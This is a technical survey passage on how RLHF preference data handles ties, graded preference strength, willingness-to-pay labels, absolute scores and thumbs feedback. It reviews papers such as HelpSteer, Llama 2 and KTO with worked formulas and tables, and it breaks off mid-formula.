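Christiano and colleagues say that ties give the reward model significant information "as long as they are not too common". They were discussing a program that stood in for raters and often declared a tie because neither Atari clip contained any points. The limit makes sense because a reward model could fit a dataset of only ties by giving everything the same reward.

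A pair left out of the training data has no direct effect on the reward model. Leaving it out is reasonable if the rater had no basis for judging, since a half-and-half label would count the rater's ignorance as evidence that the clips are equally good. However, the reward model still scores both clips, and so ranks them, using what it learned from other pairs. If raters mostly skip long technical answers, the reward model will have few labels for such answers, but training will still push the policy towards the ones the reward model scores highly.

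### Forbidding ties and discarding them

Some developers don't let raters report a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, each judged by three to five raters. Raters could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or report that neither was valid. NVIDIA removed every comparison for which even one rater reported that neither answer was valid. It then converted the other judgements to numbers, averaged the three that agreed most and rounded the result. If two raters thought A slightly better and one thought B slightly better, the average rounds to zero, so the dataset contains ties that no rater reported. NVIDIA published these ties but did not train its reward models on them.

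When raters must choose between two answers but have no preference, what the reward model learns depends on how they choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that such raters pick at random. Over many similar pairs, random choices have the same average effect as half-and-half labels, with more noise. But if the raters tend to pick the first answer or the longer one, the data will contain a consistent preference that nobody holds, and the reward model will learn it.

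Liu and colleagues argue that near-ties are common in data from interfaces that don't allow ties. They cite other researchers who trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data and found many pairs in which the average gap between the two answers' rewards was close to zero. In one, the user wants help with a running routine, and both answers ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind. A rater might well call that a tie. In another pair, with an average gap of zero, one answer lists themes in *Oliver Twist* and the other is a rambling paragraph about poverty. Many people would clearly prefer one of those answers, so a small gap between learned rewards does not reliably show that raters would see a tie.

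The most common approach is to discard ties. In its report on Llama 3, Meta says its DPO training used only pairs in which raters had called one answer "better" or "significantly better". According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their data, Meta also filtered out similar answers before training its reward model. Discarding ties removes labels that are likely to be noisy, but it also wastes raters' work. More of that work is wasted if ties become more common as models improve, as Meta believed had happened with Llama 2.

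Discarding ties also removes the evidence that would keep the rewards of similar answers close together. Two papers on video generation describe the effect. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that the plain Bradley–Terry loss often gives tied pairs sizeable reward gaps. *SoliReward* (2025) argues that training only on wins and losses widens the gaps between rewards and creates spikes of high reward, which a generator learns to exploit. To prevent this, it adds pairs of good videos as ties. This treats any two good videos as equally good, so training can pull a video that barely passes and an outstanding one towards the same reward.

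Keeping ties as half-and-half labels is the simplest alternative. *RENEW* (2026) compared this with discarding them in three simulated puzzles and found small differences with no consistent winner. However, the judge was a program that declared a tie only when two predictions were exactly equally wrong, so the ties had none of the ambiguity of human ones. *EditReward* (2025), a paper on image editing, notes that an overall tie often hides opposite strengths. For example, one image may follow the instruction more closely while the other looks better. The method turns each such tie into two training examples, with a different image winning in each. For a reward model that gives each image a single score, these are equivalent to one half-and-half label with double weight. A model would need separate scores for the different qualities to represent the trade-off.

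### Formulas that include ties

The remaining option is to treat a tie as a third outcome and predict its probability. Two long-established formulas do this by adding one parameter, ν, to the Bradley–Terry model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes both.

Rao and Kupper (1967) started from the limits of perception. In their model, a rater perceives the true reward gap plus some random noise, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold α. A therefore wins with probability σ(rA − rB − α). In terms of the strengths pA and pB, with ν = e^α:

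P(A wins) = pA / (pA + ν pB)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) pA pB / [(pA + ν pB)(pB + ν pA)]

Davidson (1970) started from Luce's choice axiom, a principle in the theory of choice. The axiom holds that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, so adding a tie button should leave the ratio of wins for A to wins for B at pA/pB. Davidson also required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which makes ties most common between equal answers. The result is:

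P(A wins) = pA / (pA + pB + 2ν√(pA pB))

P(tie) = 2ν√(pA pB) / (pA + pB + 2ν√(pA pB))

With ν at 1 in Rao and Kupper's formula or 0 in Davidson's, ties disappear and Bradley–Terry returns. Chen, Yang and colleagues chose values of 3 and 1, with which two equal answers tie half the time. If A's reward is higher than B's by 1, the predictions, rounded to whole percentages, are:

| Formula | A wins | Tie | B wins |
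|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73% | none | 27% |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 48% | 42% | 11% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 39% | 47% | 14% |

In Davidson's formula, adding a tie button turns 47% of each answer's wins into ties. In Rao and Kupper's, it turns 35% of A's wins and 59% of B's into ties. B loses a larger share because it is the weaker answer. It wins only when noise outweighs its disadvantage, and Rao and Kupper's threshold requires the noise to be larger still.

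The effect of discarding ties therefore depends on which formula is right. If Davidson's is, A still wins 73% of the remaining votes, and a plain Bradley–Terry model learns the correct gap of 1. If Rao and Kupper's is, A wins 81% and the learned gap is 1.47. Labelling ties half-and-half, or forcing a choice that people then make at random, shrinks the learned gap to 0.50 under Davidson's formula and 0.77 under Rao and Kupper's.

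Liu and colleagues proved this shrinkage for Rao and Kupper's formula and consider it a serious bias. The better answer always keeps the higher reward, though, so the effect is milder than that suggests. With ν at 3, very small reward gaps shrink by a quarter, and even the largest lose no more than 0.51. Davidson's formula with ν at 1 exactly halves every gap, which only changes the unit of reward. A developer could compensate by adjusting β, the constant that sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference model.

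For data without ties, Liu and colleagues propose correcting the loss for the expected shrinkage. They also trained models on data with ties, and the formula that included ties did better than plain Bradley–Terry. But language models had labelled those ties, because the researchers could not find enough human data with ties.

### Training DPO with ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues also worked without human ties when they tested whether tied pairs are useful in DPO. For translation, they had a model produce 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two different versions with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries of online posts, they ran DPO on all of an existing set of comparisons, then treated the pair with the smallest difference in learned reward for each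 post as a tie.

Adding these tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. On all three tasks (two in translation and one in summarisation), the best policies came from training on clear pairs alone. Ordinary DPO has no label for a tie, so the researchers labelled the slightly better answer in each tied pair as the winner. The experiment therefore shows the harm from treating near-ties as wins, but doesn't test half-and-half labels. The policies trained with ties also stayed closer to the reference model.

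The researchers then replaced Bradley–Terry inside DPO with each of the two formulas. Each new loss still widens the gap between the answers' implied rewards when one answer wins, but pushes the gap towards zero when they tie. With the same tied pairs included, both variants performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, while drifting less from the reference model. Using ties did not clearly raise the best quality the policy reached.

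The researchers also tested the policies on translations outside the training data. With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average gap of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it usually assigned near-certain probability to one of two nearly identical translations being better. The Rao–Kupper variant had an average gap of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. It correctly identified 72% of the ties and 75% of the clear pairs, compared with 33% and 87% for ordinary DPO.

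These results are evidence that the tie formulas work when a tie means, as the formulas assume, that two answers are close on one scale. BLEURT differences measure that closeness directly. A human tie may also mean that both answers are bad or that the rater gave up, and neither formula has a separate outcome for those cases.

### What ties on public leaderboards depend on

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether ties are evidence of equality. They studied three sets of arena votes, covering text chat, web search and questions about images, in which 30–40% of votes were ties. Leaderboards usually move two models' ratings closer together after a tie. The researchers went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the ratings so far, with and without these adjustments.

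Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved the predictions by a relative 1–3%, even though the results to predict still included ties. For Bradley–Terry ratings on the search data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes did not help, so the gain came from leaving out ties specifically. This small gain appeared for nearly every combination of dataset and rating system.

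The researchers suspected that ties depend more on the prompt than on the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. This makes sense because any competent model can answer a question like "What is the capital of France?", and there is only one right answer. Most other scores made no significant difference. How close the models' ratings were also hardly mattered, although ties were slightly rarer between the most unequal models.

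Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a much stronger connection between ties and how evenly matched two models are. Lee looked at pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, meaning votes that named a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall but 21.1% among pairs whose decisive votes split between 50–50 and 60–40. Across all the pairs, the tie rate fell as one model's advantage grew, with a correlation of −0.575.

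Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measure closeness. Lee used votes from direct comparisons of the two models, while Tang and colleagues used overall ratings, which can miss how a particular pair compares. Tang and colleagues' tie rate of 30–40% is also close to the combined share of ties and "both are bad" votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu report, which suggests that their rate includes both kinds of vote. If so, votes about two failed answers to hard prompts would make any relationship between closeness and true ties harder to see.

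Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that people called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But when people chose between two versions, their votes were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted. The researchers therefore gave related models their own tie parameter and a separate multiplier for how one-sided the other votes were. With ties discarded, the multiplier for versions of the same model was 1.37, meaning that the votes were as one-sided as Bradley–Terry would predict for a score gap 37% larger. The multiplier was 1.21 when they included every tie in Davidson's formula and 1.43 when they included only plain ties.

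Two answers sampled from one policy are also closely related, so the same pattern could occur in preference data. Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since they scored whole models and a reward model scores individual answers. That difference also matters for Tang and colleagues' result. If two models both answer an easy question correctly, the tie is poor evidence that the models are equally capable, but the reward model only needs to learn that those two answers deserve the same reward, and the tie is good evidence of that.

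### When several answers are acceptable

Another way to find out whether both answers are good is to ask about each separately. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, did this in Malaysia, where people may accept different answers for cultural, religious or regional reasons. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence. It could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

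The study had 20 participants and used 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions. Three language models each wrote an answer to every prompt. Three participants then marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept any number of the three answers, including none.

For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority. The researchers call the additional answers a "hidden consensus", which a system would lose if it kept only the most widely accepted answer. They take this as evidence that people accept different answers from different but legitimate points of view.

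The 79% figure doesn't support that interpretation by itself, because the participants accepted most of what they saw. Of 963 judgements, 625 (65%) were acceptances. Suppose each judgement were independent and had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, regardless of the answer or the participant. At least two of three people would then accept a given answer about 72% of the time, and at least two of a prompt's three answers would be accepted by a majority about 80% of the time.

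This simple calculation also fits the rest of the distribution. It predicts about 2 prompts with no majority-supported answer, 18 with one and 86 with more than one, and the actual numbers were 1, 21 and 85. This doesn't show that people judged at random, and their written reasons suggest they didn't. In one case, all three participants accepted practical advice about using Malay in a private company, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and workplace norms. But the headline figure would have been nearly the same if the answers' content had not affected people's judgements.

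The researchers also report that keeping a single winner for each prompt made the first answer look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the others, although all three had similar support. But 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for the top answer, so these totals depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties.

The simpler finding, that participants often accept more than one answer, is more secure. Participants who saw three answers did so in 70% of cases, and a forced choice would have recorded only their favourite. A reward model trained on such choices would not necessarily rate the other answers as unacceptable, since it scores every answer and the gaps between scores may be small. Much of the loss of variety comes later, when training pushes the policy towards whichever answer scores highest.

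## How strongly one answer is preferred

Many developers also ask raters how much better the preferred answer is, usually with grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". Meta's seven-point scale for evaluating Llama 2 had "About the same" in the middle. With an even number of options, raters have to favour one answer. On the eight-point scale for early Claude models that Lambert shows, a rater with no preference has to pick one of the two middle options, so the weakest grades include both slight preferences and no preference.

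In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest grade of preference and treated the rest as plain choices of equal weight. An overwhelming preference therefore had the same effect on training as one just above the weakest grade.

Reducing grades to "chosen" and "rejected" can discard information about pairs nobody compared. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B. If the grades mean the same thing in both comparisons, B is better than C. Without the grades, we would know only that A was preferred to both.

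Raters' choices are also easier to predict when they grade the preference as stronger. In *Llama 2*, a reward model trained without these grades agreed with raters on 79.1% of the pairs they had graded "significantly better", but on only 54.5% of those graded "negligibly better or unsure".

### Building grades into the loss

For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta used the grades by subtracting a margin m from the reward gap:

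loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades, from strongest to weakest, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the chosen answer already leads by 1 point of reward, a margin of 3 increases the gradient that widens the gap from 0.27 to 0.88. With no margin, the gradient would be that large if the chosen answer were 2 points behind.

The larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but overall accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.9%. They also pushed rewards towards two extremes, which Meta noted could affect the later reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale.

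A margin also means that the gap between two answers' rewards no longer gives the share of raters who would choose each answer. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap under plain Bradley–Terry is 0.85. If all the raters grade their choice "slightly better" and training uses a margin of 1, the best-fitting gap is 1.43.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the margin with two other methods. One, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference. The other treats a grade as a probability, so that "significantly better" might count as a 95% chance of winning. The table shows how strongly each method widens the reward gap for the strongest grade of preference. A negative number means that training narrows the gap.

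| Loss | Push when the gap is 1 | Push when the gap is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Margin of 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Loss multiplied by 3 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 95% label | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these numbers by intuition, without a model of how people assign grades. The grades are only ordinal, so the step from "slightly better" to "better" may not equal the step from "better" to "much better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses equal spacing by default.

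Their alternative learns the boundaries between grades along with the rewards. It extends Rao and Kupper's formula for ties by giving each grade its own range of perceived gaps (the true gap plus noise):

P(grade) = σ(upper boundary − gap) − σ(lower boundary − gap)

If a rater chooses "slightly better" whenever they perceive a gap between 0.5 and 1.5, they will choose it 24% of the time when the true gap is 1.

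Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA's human grades with three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Their best version beat all three hand-set methods in 7 of the 12 combinations. It predicted the exact grade for 30% of held-out pairs and came within one grade for 73%. The other methods, with boundaries fitted afterwards, reached at most 16% and 49%.

They also report that the reward model's mistakes were 87% smaller on average than with plain Bradley–Terry, at 0.50 points of reward instead of 3.83. This figure is harder to interpret because the unit of reward is arbitrary and their method penalises large boundaries, which tends to keep all the gaps small. The number of mistakes, which doesn't depend on the unit, fell by 35%.

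The *ResponseRank* experiments suggest that asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer adds little. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues used a dataset in which four raters judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. Their method sorts comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to give stronger ones larger gaps in reward between the two answers. Sorting each rater's comparisons by stated strength raised a benchmark score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Sorting by how many of the four raters agreed raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement may have helped because it identifies reliable labels, which are useful for predicting choices whether or not the choices matter much.

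### Comparing two preferences

A rater can also express strength without a scale, by saying which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use the reward gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −ln σ(gap_stronger − gap_weaker)

The margin changes as the rewards change. Within each update, training treats the reward gap for the weaker preference as a fixed number, because it could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing that preference.

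The strength labels in the experiments came from models. One experiment used quality scores that language models had given to the answers. In another, GPT-4.1 compared randomly paired preferences from a set of 5,000. With a reward model as judge, the policy trained on GPT-4.1's labels beat ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time, while a policy with margins taken directly from the scores did so 56.9% of the time. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer barely changed.

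In the first experiment, a different way of pairing preferences raised that accuracy to 80%, from 71% for ordinary DPO. But accuracy was slightly higher when the researchers replaced the strength labels with random ones, so the gain probably came from how they selected the pairs. Random labels did reduce the quality of the policies' answers, which is better evidence that the strengths were useful. The researchers did not test whether people can compare preferences reliably.

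### Why agreement is a poor measure of importance

Without strength labels, the Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people agree. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this confuses how obvious a difference is with how much it matters. Suppose the answers in one pair differ only by an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair one answer gives sound medical advice and the other gives dangerous advice. If nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as equally important.

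The implied reward gap can be larger for a trivial error than for a dangerous one. If 95% of raters choose the answer without a spelling slip, the gap is 2.9. If only 70% choose the answer without a dangerous medical error, because the other 30% miss the error, the gap is 0.85. The gap is relative to the noise in people's choices, so it tracks importance only if that noise is similar for every pair.

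*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies a related problem: when people want different things, choice frequencies cannot reliably show which of two answers has the greater total benefit, unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its benefit. Bradley–Terry's curve flattens out for strong preferences. Suppose three people would each gain 2 units from answer A and two people would each gain 5 from B. Bradley–Terry predicts that A wins 53% of the time, although B's total benefit is 10 and A's is 6.

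### The theorem on ordinal feedback

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that sees only which answer is better can always find the model its developer would most prefer, however much data it has. The algorithm must choose from a limited set of feasible models, and the developer compares whole models, taking every prompt into account.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and Model 2 writes the better poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and so prefers Model 1. Another cares more about the poem and so prefers Model 2. Both agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their preference data are identical. An algorithm given identical data returns the same model to both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

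The result depends on having to make a trade-off. If a third model gave both of the better answers, both developers would want it, and the choices alone would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in practice by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. This is consistent with a trade-off between prompts, although a higher loss does not always mean a worse answer.

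The theorem concerns whether an algorithm can always choose correctly, which is a demanding standard. It doesn't establish how often an algorithm will choose wrongly or how much worse the result will be. The proof also treats each label as a fixed fact about which answer is better, so it doesn't rule out recovering strength of preference from random variation in repeated choices, which is the aim of the Bradley–Terry model. The arguments against that approach are the spelling example and the fact that most pairs have only one label.

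A label showing which preference is stronger would be enough to decide the case with two prompts, but it might not be enough with three, because one large improvement could be worth more or less than two smaller ones combined.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum want numbers that add up across prompts, so they use willingness to pay, a standard measure in economics. The rater states the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If that amount is w, the loss is the squared error:

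loss = (r_better − r_worse − w)²

If an improvement is worth $5, training widens the gap until it reaches 5 and narrows it if it exceeds 5. A $5 improvement then counts as much as five $1 improvements. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method finds the developer's preferred model if the amounts are accurate and the data cover every possible prompt and pair of answers.

Five hired raters gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on pairs from Anthropic's preference data and Chatbot Arena. They reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing. One pair with a high value, 6.34, had a question about common data structures, and the rejected answer was the spreadsheet error message "#NAME?". In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both answers gave a reasonable explanation of the term "nuclear family".

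The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which real and hypothetical payments gave broadly similar results. Exaggeration would do little harm if each rater exaggerated every amount by the same factor, because the researchers divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. It would matter if people exaggerated more for medical errors than for bad prose, because the method depends on the ratio between those amounts.

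Dividing by the standard deviation also only partly solves the problem that money means different things to different people. It gives every rater the same spread of values, even if one judged mostly serious errors and another mostly matters of style. Only one rater judged each pair in the training data, so the conversion can't be checked by comparing raters' values for the same pair. On a separate shared set, the raters' judgements matched about 67% of the time. Some of the values were not amounts of money, because the researchers also tried asking raters to value each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

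The main result is that training on the amounts reduced the squared error in predicting held-out amounts by 56% compared with ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the amounts therefore contain information that choices lack, because the two errors would be similar if the amounts were only noise. But the errors could differ even then. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average amount, which is the best available prediction even when the amounts are random. Ordinary DPO isn't trained to predict amounts, and with one label per pair, its loss keeps falling as the predicted gap between the two answers widens. A fairer test would first rescale ordinary DPO's predictions to fit the amounts as closely as possible.

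Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in each choice, but makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary from pair to pair. So the model could still be right even though their amounts were more concentrated around the middle than a logistic distribution, which they also give as evidence against it.

### Effects on the trained models

The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment small enough for raters to judge whole models. Two models differed on three prompts. Raters chose between the answers, stated amounts and then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, and ordinary DPO did so 83% of the time. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, where training on amounts was right in 92% and DPO in 33%. (These add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the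 rater had no overall preference.)

This tests the amounts against a separate judgement, though the same people gave both and may have tried to be consistent. The size of the effect is also less certain because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after it showed promising results.

In a second experiment, a reward model supplied both the choices and the exact strength of each preference. The policy trained on strengths achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This shows how useful accurate strengths would be, but the strengths people report are much noisier.

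The third experiment trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the human amounts:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only where the difference was substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only where the difference was stylistic | 66.7% | 55.6% |
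| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since the new method did better on important differences and worse on style. But both models picked the preferred answer at about the rate expected by chance, so neither had learned much. The results also depended heavily on DPO's constant β. At 0.01, the new method picked the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both did so only 34% of the time. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning were nearly identical.

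### When the order is enough

To return the best of several answers to one prompt, a system only needs their ranking. Rankings are also enough to choose between two models if one gives the better answer to every prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that even when comparisons aren't enough to find the best policy, they can still lead to one whose total benefit is fairly close to the best.

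The strength of a preference can matter even for a single prompt, because a policy assigns probabilities to answers. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. One policy always gives B, while another gives A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. The second has the higher average value only if the gap between A and B is more than a ninth of the gap between B and C. If A is slightly clearer than B but C is dangerous, the first policy is better, so the ranking of the answers isn't enough to determine which policy is better.

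Developers can supply some of the missing information about how much a preference matters, for example by giving medical prompts more weight in training. Raters then only have to choose between answers, and nobody has to score them. However, the weight applies to the whole prompt, so a spelling mistake in a medical answer would count for more than a dangerous error in an answer to a casual question.

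## Scores and thumbs for a single answer

An absolute judgement rates one answer on its own, so it can show whether the answer is any good, not just whether it beat another. It may be a score from 1 to 7, a set of scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, or a thumbs up or down. Lambert notes that almost everyone keeps scores only as side information, but all three kinds of judgement can also train a model directly.

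### Learning to predict a score

The standard method is regression, in which the reward model learns to output the number a rater would give. With s for the rater's score and r for the reward:

loss = (r − s)²

If the reward model predicts 4 for an answer and the rater gives it 6, training raises the predicted reward. If three raters score the same answer 6, 6 and 3, the best-fitting reward is the average, 5. Like equally spaced margins, averaging treats every step on the scale as the same size.

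Rewards learned from scores have a meaningful level, unlike those learned from comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report that reward models trained on NVIDIA's scores of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, typically give rewards within that range. Their best model trained on comparisons gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard benchmark. A developer can therefore use a score-based model to discard every answer below a fixed standard.

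Scores can also cluster at the top of the scale. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to score answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, on a scale of 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and a large share got a perfect 7. If two answers get a 7, the scores can't show which is better.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

An overall score also doesn't show why the rater gave it. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues had at least three people score each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model predicts all five scores, and their weighted sum is the reward. The table applies the weights for NVIDIA's larger model to invented scores for the two answers about freezing rice.

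| Quality | Weight | Long answer A | Short answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 3 | 4 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 2 | 1 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 4 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 5.32 | 6.14 |

B wins because verbosity has a negative weight. Without that row, A would win by 6.64 to 6.47. The raters only reported how wordy each answer was, and didn't say how to weigh correctness against length. Across the dataset, verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06). NVIDIA chose the weights by searching for those that gave the best results on RewardBench, so they reflect what that benchmark favours.

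The search also gave helpfulness a weight of 0.65 for a smaller model and 0.30 for the larger one. Raters' scores for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so shifting weight between them changes little. Using helpfulness alone lowered the larger model's result by only 1%. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0%, slightly higher than the 92.4% for one trained on all five qualities.

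The separate scores are more useful for adapting a model to what different users want. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the five qualities to define different targets, so the same data can test whether a model adapts to each. One user might want short, simple answers and another long, technical ones.

NVIDIA's scores were also partly relative. Raters scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, because NVIDIA had found that this gave better-calibrated scores. If one answer was much better, raters were supposed to give it a much higher helpfulness score. For the 2025 successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues collected only graded choices, with no scores for separate qualities.

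### When scores and choices disagree

If scores and choices measured the same thing, the answer with the higher score would also win a direct comparison. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers. One group of 13 people scored the 1,000 answers one at a time, and another group of 13 chose between the answers in each pair or called them equal. Four people judged each answer or pair, and the main analysis combined the judgements of three of them.

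The two methods gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its detailed results reverse these figures.) The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of verdicts.

| | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Answer 1 scores higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
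| Answer 2 scores higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Most of the disagreement comes from "equal" verdicts. In 45.0% of pairs, one method produced an "equal" verdict and the other produced a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. When both produced a winner, it was the same answer about two times in three.

Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of this. To measure it, Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule gives 63.1% for the table, so scores matched choices about as well as one person's choices matched other people's. The comparison is rough because the table combines three people's judgements on each side, which should reduce noise and raise agreement. The format may therefore still have some effect, but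 the 59.4% figure greatly overstates it.

The results for GPT-3.5 are better evidence that format matters, because the same model gave both kinds of judgement. Its scores and choices disagreed in 58% of 42,000 comparisons. Again, most cases involved an "equal" verdict, and only 8.9% were reversals. Some of the "equal" verdicts arose because the procedure recorded "equal" whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the model's choice.

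Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they score a single answer than when they compare two. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one because the other seemed dull, while people who scored the denser answer marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which density raises scores and accuracy decides comparisons, so it is hard to draw a general rule from the examples.

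*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to a later replication. The same raters scored both answers and then chose between them. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the choice. Among pairs with equal scores, 45.5% still had a consistent winner, which supports the idea that scores miss small differences. However, raters who had just scored both answers could easily make their choice match, and NVIDIA had removed the 10% of pairs on which raters disagreed most. The study therefore probably understates the effect of format. A cleaner test would draw both groups of raters from one pool and have a third group repeat the task in the same format, to measure how much raters disagree even when the format doesn't change.

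### Which model looks better

The format also affected comparisons between trained models. Bansal and colleagues had too few human judgements to train reward models, so they trained one on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People then judged the picked answers against those of an older OpenAI model, either by choosing between two answers or by scoring each one separately.

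| How people judged | Gain from training on scores | Gain from training on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between answers | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Scoring each answer | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are increases in win rate over a randomly picked Alpaca answer. Each kind of training did better when people judged in the matching format. But the difference under scoring is only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with 553 prompts. The more notable result is that the choice-trained model's lead of almost 6 points disappeared under scoring.

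*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared training on scores with training on choices, using human judgements of the same answers. The best model trained on scores reached 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best trained from scratch on choices reached 92.7%. The choice-based model needed the strength of each preference to reach that result. Without it, plain Bradley–Terry training reached 91.5%. Training on scores first and then on choices reached 93.7%, so each probably contains some information that the other lacks.

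### Training on thumbs

A thumbs up or down is a score with two values. A developer can train a reward model on thumbs as an ordinary classifier that predicts the probability of a thumbs up. DPO can't use thumbs directly because it needs a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss that trains the policy on single answers labelled good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

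In a comparison, the other answer serves as the baseline. KTO has to supply one. As in DPO, it starts from how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference policy does:

r = ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It then compares r with a baseline z, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference overall. To estimate z cheaply, the program matches each prompt in a batch with another prompt's answer, averages r over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. The losses are:

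good answer: loss = λ_good × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

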